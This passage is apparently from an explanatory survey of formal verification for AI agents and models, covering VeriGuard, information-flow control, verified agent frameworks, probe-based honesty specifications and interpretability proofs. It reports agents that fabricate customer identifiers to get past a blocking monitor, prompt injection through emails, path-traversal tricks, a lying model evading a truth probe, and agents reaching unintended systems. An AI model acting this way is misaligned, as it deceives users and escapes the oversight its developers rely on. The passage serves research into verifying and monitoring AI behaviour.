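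| Model | Attacks that succeed without a defence | Tasks completed with the guardrail | Tasks completed with VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

VeriGuard is clearly more useful than the guardrail, but these results give no evidence that the proofs made it safer. When the researchers added its components one at a time, the attack success rate fell to 0% before they added formal verification. A proof might still prevent failures on inputs that the benchmark doesn't contain.

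### After a block

An agent that does nothing satisfies every policy that only forbids actions, just as a model that refuses everything can satisfy a specification of harmlessness. The software's response to a violation therefore matters a great deal. Miculicich and colleagues compared several responses using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ending the task stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. Blocking only the offending tool call let it complete 44.6% of tasks. Telling the agent which policy it had broken and asking for a new plan raised this to 62.1%, but 11.9% of attacks then succeeded. The 63.3% in the table comes from combining the last two responses.

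In their survey, Dantas and colleagues highlight a study of customer-service agents in which a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After being blocked, they often made up customer identifiers to get past the authentication step. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding as very low because it comes from one study with two open-weight models, and they give the same rating to seven of the field's nine main claims.

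### Tracking where data came from

The one-bit rule blocks the lunch order because it records only that the assistant has read a secret, not where the secret went. Information-flow control instead labels each piece of data. The label can specify who may read the data and whether its source is trustworthy. When software combines two pieces of data, the result gets the restrictions of both. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives a policy based on these labels, under which a call may send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

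Suppose Ana and Ben may read a report, while Ben and Chen may read a budget. Only Ben may read a summary of both, so the framework lets the agent send it only to Ben. A lunch order that the software put together without either document carries neither restriction. The framework thus uses labels to approximate the relational specification that nothing sent out depends on a secret, without comparing any runs.

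Language models make the labels hard to maintain, since nobody can easily tell which parts of a prompt influenced a reply. The basic version of FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), gives each reply the restrictions of everything in the prompt. The paper calls this sound but possibly too conservative. If the agent also reads a file that only Ana and Chen may read, no single person may read all three documents, so the agent can't send its next reply to anyone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion and warns that conservative restrictions can stop agents from completing legitimate tasks.

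CaMeL, a design of this kind, reduces the problem by using two models, and FIDES can do the same. One model plans the work but never reads untrusted content. The other reads the content, and the software passes its results along without showing them to the planner. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes this as separating control flow, which determines the calls an agent makes, from data flow, which supplies the values in them. If an email contains the instruction "forward all invoices to this address", the planner never reads it and so can't add a call that obeys it. But if the user asked the agent to pay an invoice, a permitted payment could still use a false amount from the invoice unless the policy also restricts untrusted amounts.

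Such a system guarantees that every call it carries out satisfies the policy on labels, so the labels have to be right. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai and Wen (2026) argue that traditional tracking fails for language models because information also spreads through paraphrases, through its influence on decisions, and through memory that an agent keeps between sessions. On 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks, their tracker detected such flows substantially better than FIDES, but this does not guarantee that it finds every flow.

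### A proof about the framework

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove something about the framework itself. They chose PocketFlow, an agent framework of about 100 lines, and modelled it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In the proof, the language model is a procedure with no body. Its declaration states only that it returns a typed action, so the verifier has to consider every action it could return. The specification has the form

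for all s and a: Π(s, a, e, s′),

where s is the framework's state, a is the action from the model, e is the event that the framework then emits, s′ is the next state and Π is the policy. This has the same shape as the specifications of networks, but the input region now contains every possible action in every state the framework can reach. As with the filtered chatbot, the proof doesn't depend on the model, so it still holds if the developer switches to a more capable one.

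The policy for PocketFlow has three rules. The agent may read files only in its workspace, may use only the tools on a list, and may take only a limited number of steps. The proof that the framework enforces them works as follows:

1. Describe the framework as a simple abstract machine, and prove that each of its steps satisfies the policy whatever action arrives.
2. Show that every step of a more detailed model of the framework matches a step of the abstract machine, with the same action and a corresponding event.
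3. Conclude by induction from the starting state that every event in every trace of the detailed model satisfies the policy.

If the model outputs a request for a forbidden file, the framework emits an event that has no effect. Dafny checked each path through the workflow in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds and then compiled the verified code to Python. Because Π can refer to the state, such a proof could also cover the salaries rule if the monitor's bit is stored in s.

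The value of such a proof depends on its conditions. The condition on reading files requires the path to start with the name of the workspace folder. If the check only compares text, the path "/workspace/../salaries" passes, even though the two dots mean "go up one folder" and the file is outside the workspace. Other software would then have to resolve such paths before the check.

### Effects that bypass the interface

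The theorem covers only events that the framework emits. It rules out forbidden effects on the world only if all the agent's effects pass through the action interface, an assumption Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. This assumption fails if the agent can call Python directly, open a network connection by another route, or exploit a bug in the operating system. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents accessed external systems that their developers had not meant them to access, so developers also have to make sure the assumption holds.

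Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. Sandboxes can fail too. The paper mentions a Linux kernel flaw that let programs gain extra privileges and went undetected for nearly a decade. The framework and the sandbox protect against different failures, but only the framework comes with a proof.

The interface also has to be narrow. If one of the permitted actions is "run this shell command", every effect may still pass through the interface, but the policy has to separate safe programs from unsafe ones. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can do that correctly for all programs. The developer can either block some safe programs along with the unsafe ones or accept that some unsafe ones will run. AgentSpec's Python agent had this problem, which may be why its rules worked less well than the robot's.

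### Lies and harmless-looking actions

Moon and Varshney explicitly exclude truthfulness and non-deception, because these depend on what the AI's words mean. A policy can require that an agent email only the company's customers, and a verified framework can enforce this without exception. But the agent can still tell a customer that a refund is on its way when it isn't. Whether this is a lie or a mistake depends on what the agent believes, which appears in neither the action nor the trace. The developer could restrict emails to approved templates, as in the pharmacy example, but this makes the agent less useful. Having a classifier read each email instead brings back the classifier's errors.

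Other actions are harmful only in some circumstances. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. This is fine if the money goes to the user's son Bob, but the agent might instead pay a new employee also named Bob. They also note that a hospital may forbid an agent to adjust medication doses by itself, while a research laboratory allows it. A policy can handle both cases if the software records who Bob is and where the agent works. It can't account for facts that nobody has recorded, such as a fraudster having taken over the son's account. To cover those facts, someone would need a model of the world like the one in the proposal for guaranteed safe AI.

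Policies over traces help prevent combinations of actions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. A set of forbidden prompt-answer pairs couldn't rule these out. For example, a monitor can record two purchases and block the third, as long as someone has listed the combination and all three appear in the same trace.

### Who writes the policy?

Experts can write good rules for a narrow domain, but each new tool or kind of risk may need more rules, so researchers have asked language models to write them. In a test by Wang and colleagues, rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87.26% of risky programs. Some rules failed because they were too narrow. When asked to protect sensitive configuration files, the model sometimes wrote rules that covered only the files in its examples. A rule for driving in fog or rain limited the car's speed only in the fast lane. Other rules were too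 broad. The model turned the requirement "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results" into a ban on all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

Dantas and colleagues consider this translation the field's main bottleneck. On one benchmark, 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations from English into a formal planning language were grammatically valid, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2% of cases. The benchmark used descriptions of planning problems, not safety policies, and newer models may do much better. But a verifier would still accept a formula that is grammatically valid and has the wrong meaning.

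In VeriGuard, a language model writes both the policy function and the conditions it must meet. If both contain the same misunderstanding, the proof still succeeds. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the result is sound only if the user checks that the conditions express what they meant. When no user is available to answer questions about the request, the system chooses the most plausible interpretation itself.

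Moon and Varshney found a less obvious failure when they had Claude models write the formal specification and the proof. One workflow fetched documents, but its policy template had fields only for file reads and tool calls. When the model writing the policy was given the workflow's code, it left the list of tool calls empty because fetching a document was neither a file read nor a tool call. The rule "every tool call on the list is permitted" is true of an empty list, so Dafny verified the specification even though it did not restrict which documents the agent could fetch. The specification had also passed three automated quality checks. When the model was not given the code, it recorded each fetched document as a tool call, so the rule did restrict which documents the agent could fetch.

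## Can a specification refer to a model's internal representations?

A verifier can check a condition on a network's hidden values if someone adds those values to its outputs. Let h(x) be the list of values in one hidden layer when the network reads x. The extended network returns both h(x) and f(x), and the specification becomes

for all x in R: Q(x, h(x), f(x)),

where R is the input region. This doesn't require a new kind of verifier, because copying values to the output is a linear step.

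The small network from the first section computes y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If u is the value of its second ReLU, the specification "whenever u > 0.8, y < 0.4" is true on the unit square. When u is above 0.8, x₁ exceeds x₂ by more than 0.8. Since x₁ is at most 1, x₂ is below 0.2, so y, which equals 2x₂ there, is below 0.4.

Now double the weights that lead into this unit and halve the weight that leads out:

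y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ½ ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂).

The output is the same as before for every input, but the specification is now false. At (1, 0.5), for example, u is 1 and y is 1. Two networks can therefore compute the same function while only one satisfies the specification, so the specification doesn't express a functional property.

### A candidate specification for honesty

This is what honesty needs if the identical-answers argument is right, because the lying bridge model and the sincere one differ only inside. Suppose researchers have found a feature, a number computed from the hidden values, that is high when the model represents a claim p as true. Call it b(x). A candidate specification is

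for all x in R: b(x) > τ ⇒ the reply to x does not assert not-p.

Let p be "the bridge is dangerous". When the report lists three cracks, both the lying model and the sincere model reply that the bridge is safe. The lying model fails because it gives this reply while its feature is above the threshold τ, whereas the sincere model passes because its feature stays below τ.

The feature could come from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's hidden values. The simplest kind takes a weighted sum of those values. If the specification uses such a probe and the answer is one word, it contains only linear inequalities, so it is as decidable as any other linear specification. For longer replies, the specification still needs an oracle that recognises assertions and a bound on how often the model makes them.

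The specification expresses honesty only under three premises:

- **The feature tracks belief.** People train a truth probe on statements they have labelled true or false, so it may learn what people would accept as true, like the second reporter in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge". A model that knew better than most people and said so would then fail.
- **It keeps tracking belief throughout the region.** If the feature stays low on some prompts where the model does believe p, the specification allows any reply to those prompts.
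- **It keeps tracking belief after training.** Retraining can rescale a hidden value, as in the small network, or move the information elsewhere.

The third premise is especially doubtful if developers train a model to meet the specification. Training can succeed by changing the reply or by pushing b(x) below τ. The lying model could keep its count of cracks in values that the probe doesn't read, pass the check and go on lying. If b(x) never exceeds τ, the model satisfies the specification vacuously, so developers would also have to report how often b(x) exceeds τ.

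Even with all three premises, the specification covers only explicit falsehoods, as MASK does.

### Activation patterns

Researchers have used hidden values in specifications for image classifiers, for a reason unrelated to honesty. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) argue that regions around data points are too small to cover the images a network will meet. In one example from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the training image closest to a test image of a 1 differs from it by 0.53 in at least one pixel. But changing that training image by only 0.2 per pixel can make the network call it an 8, so any verified box around it must be much too small to contain the test image. They report that such boxes cover 0% of test images.

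They propose to describe a region by what happens inside the network. An activation pattern lists some ReLUs that must be active and some that must be inactive, and leaves the rest free. To find the pattern for a digit, they run the network on all its training images and apply a threshold δ:

1. If at least a share δ of the images activate a ReLU, the pattern requires it to be active.
2. If at most a share 1 − δ activate it, the pattern requires it to be inactive.
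3. Otherwise, the pattern ignores it.

With δ = 1, every training image of the digit follows the pattern. Lowering δ adds ReLUs to the pattern, so fewer images follow it. The table gives the total counts for all ten digits on the 10,000 test images.

| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
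| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

Geng and colleagues used the verifier Marabou to prove that every possible input following the δ = 0.99 pattern for the digit 1 gets the label 1. This pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. They also proved that no input can follow the δ = 0.99 patterns for two different digits.

A specification can also combine a pattern with a box. Seven MNIST inputs had known counterexamples in boxes of at most 0.05, the largest size in the 2021 verification competition. When the region included only inputs in the box that also matched the δ = 0.99 pattern, the network was robust for all seven at 0.05 and for six of them at 0.3.

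The CIFAR-10 experiment used seven photographs with known counterexamples and checked only whether each could receive one particular wrong label. In boxes of size 0.12, ten times the original, patterns with δ = 0.90 allowed proofs for three of the seven, while patterns with δ = 0.99 allowed none. On MNIST, patterns with δ = 0.90 cover only 8% of test images, so the larger boxes may contain few additional photographs that anyone would take.

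Geng and colleagues suggest that their pattern could serve as a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1, but it seems closer to a definition of what this network classifies as a 1. The proof connects the network's internal state with its label, but not with what the picture shows. They acknowledge that their regions contain "garbage" images as well as good ones. The evidence that the pattern picks out real 1s comes from testing rather than proof, as no test image of another digit follows it.

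### Explanations that help with the proof

An internal description can also be useful without appearing in the specification. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, then worked out how the models do it. A model gives each number a weight that increases by a factor of about 3.4 when the number goes up by 1, so the largest number gets most of the weight. The model then copies the number with the most weight to the output.

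The specification is a lower bound on the model's accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs. The researchers proved it in several ways, which relied on their explanation to different degrees.

| Proof | Approximate number of arithmetic operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Separate the model's parts and check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
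| Also use the explanation of how the weights grow | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

Understanding the model made the proof millions of times shorter, but the shortest proofs guaranteed much less accuracy, and some others of similar length guaranteed almost nothing.

If the explanation is wrong, the bound is looser but still true, because the proof assumes the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Among proofs that simplified the weights in the same way, the bound was tighter for models that the simplification fitted better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations. The honesty specification is not protected from a wrong explanation in this way, because its explanation, that b(x) represents belief in p, is part of what the specification is supposed to mean. A proof can be short and exact even if that explanation is false.

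Small errors are a problem for compact proofs too. A hundred random errors of 0.01 in either direction typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't account for their directions has to allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues studied models with one layer, compared with dozens in large language models. When they simplified each of the matrices behind the weights separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the bound became useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate.

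### Circuits with a proof

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers think produces some behaviour. To test one, they hold the rest of the network at fixed values and see whether the output stays nearly the same. They usually do this for a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that

for all x in R: ‖circuit(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ.

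They place the circuit and the full network side by side with a shared input, like the two copies of a network in a relational specification. Their algorithm starts with the whole network and removes a component only if the verifier can still prove the bound without it. The table compares this algorithm with a version that uses samples instead of the verifier, on four sets of images. The input regions are boxes around images.

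| Images | Average size of sampled / proved circuit | Sampled circuits that match throughout the region | Average time, sampled / proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.2 seconds / 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.3 seconds / 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.1 seconds / 17 minutes |
| Taxiing aircraft | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds / 3 minutes |

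All the proved circuits match throughout the region because the algorithm accepts no others. The result for sampled circuits is more informative because it shows that an explanation can fit the inputs researchers tried but fail on slightly different ones. This is a reason to doubt the second premise about the honesty feature when only tests support it.

But a proved match doesn't show that a circuit is the only explanation. In a toy example from Hadad and colleagues, a network has six internal values and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Its output always equals its second input, x₂. One internal value is a copy of x₂, so that value alone is a perfect circuit. Another is a copy of x₁, and a third is 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ. Together these two also give x₂, so they form another perfect circuit. The proof succeeds for both circuits, although they compute x₂ in different ways.

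### Replacement networks in language models

Ladner and Althoff extend this kind of verification to parts of language models. Single units inside these models often respond to many unrelated things, so researchers read features from an interpretable replacement network instead. They use two main kinds:

- A **sparse autoencoder** takes the values that pass between the model's layers and tries to reproduce them. It has a much wider hidden layer, in which only a few units are active at a time.
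- A **transcoder** takes the input to one of the model's multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts that process each token separately, and tries to reproduce the MLP's output.

For GPT-2, the replacement network turns 768 values into 24,576 possible features. Another language model then labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it.

The experiments cover five open-weight models with 124 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The researchers compared the 20 strongest features for a word before and after three levels of paraphrase. A minor paraphrase replaces one earlier word with a synonym, a medium one replaces all the earlier content words, and a major one is a language model's rewrite of the sentence. If two lists of 20 share s features, their overlap is s/(40 − s), so ten shared features give 0.33. The table gives the average overlap across all layers.

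| Model | Replacement network | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
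| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

To get these figures, the researchers recorded the internal values that the paraphrases produced, drew a box around them and searched the box for the point with the least overlap. Like a point in a synonym hull, that point may correspond to no sentence. The paper's main example, a request to "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment, has the same weakness. The opening figure shows a synonym swap that hides the biological features from a safety auditor, but according to the appendix, the point where those features disappear was found by a search inside the box. The appendix gives "somebody" for "someone" as a possible swap but doesn't show that this swap has the effect.

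### How closely the replacement matches

Features are informative about a model only if the replacement network computes nearly the same thing as the part it imitates. Ladner and Althoff call a replacement network δ-equivalent to the model on a region of internal values if, for every H in the region,

|H − autoencoder(H)| ≤ δ, or |MLP(H) − transcoder(H)| ≤ δ,

in every coordinate. The verifier receives a network that computes this difference and tries to bound it. The smallest δ that holds lies between two numbers, the largest difference that an attack can find and the smallest bound that the verifier can prove.

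In layer 1 of GPT-2, the verifier could typically prove a δ below 1 for the autoencoder. Paraphrases changed the model's own values by about as much. The match got worse in later layers, arguably until the features were no longer meaningful. Loose bounds can't fully explain this, since the differences found by attacks grew too. The other models showed the same trend. The transcoders generally matched less well than the autoencoders, perhaps because imitating a calculation is harder than copying a list of values.

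Retraining GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the differences possible anywhere in the region lowered the proved bound by about 90%. The retrained network also used 14 features on average instead of 74. But its median bound was still about 50, while the boxes around the paraphrases had a median radius of only 0.69. In a separate test with boxes of radius 0.01, retraining worsened the median bound from 11 to 30.

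The verifier can also prove that a feature stays among the top 20 throughout the region, by showing that fewer than 20 others could outrank it. Even after retraining, this worked for only two or three of the original 20 features. Part of the reason may be that GPT-2's own next-token prediction changed for 21% of minor paraphrases. An accurate replacement network should show different features when the model's behavior changes, and the experiment doesn't separate these changes from errors in the replacement.

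All of these certificates start partway through the model. At each layer, the researchers built the region from the values they had recorded there. Carrying a region of prompts through the earlier layers would have made the bounds too loose, and verifiers can't yet handle the whole model. A proof about layer 6 therefore covers a box around the values recorded for the paraphrases, and another paraphrase might produce values outside it.

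Ladner and Althoff want to connect the layers by proving that each one maps its box into the next layer's box. For layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are still about five times too small. Until the layers connect, this method can't certify a condition on a feature for a region of prompts.

### Does the proof only move the doubt to the label?

Even a perfect replacement network wouldn't determine what its features mean. Suppose a layer has two values, currently (1, 1). One autoencoder has a feature for the direction (1, 1) and reproduces both values with that feature alone. Another has a separate feature for each value and uses two features to reproduce them. Both reconstructions are exact, so δ is 0, but an auditor would see a different list of active features for each autoencoder.

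Ladner and Althoff cite evidence that autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features, and that automatic labels score about as well for models with random weights as for trained ones. A replacement network might also have no feature for what an auditor is worried about.

A proof of the honesty specification would still show that the relation between feature and answer holds on prompts that nobody tried, though not that the feature is a belief. The sampled circuits show how much doubt there can be about those prompts without a proof.

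A verifier could help with that question too, if people agree on what a belief has to be like. Of the standards that Herrmann and Levinstein propose, coherence is the easiest to formalise. If b′ is the feature for not-p, the condition is

for all x in R: b(x) ≤ τ or b′(x) ≤ τ,

which resembles the proof that no image follows the patterns of two digits. For use, the verifier could treat the feature as a free input and check whether changing it changes the answer. Accuracy can be checked wherever there is an answer key.

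These checks could expose a bad label, but a feature could pass them all and still have the wrong label. A feature for "people would believe p" could be coherent and usually accurate, and a model that writes to persuade people would use it. As with the two reporters, it could be told apart from a feature for "p is true" only in cases that people mislabel.

A failed check may be easier to interpret. If the verifier finds an input where the feature is high and the reply denies p, people can read the input and investigate, but only if it is a prompt that somebody could type. Either the reply contradicts what the model represents as true or the feature's label is wrong, and the developer would want to know in both cases.
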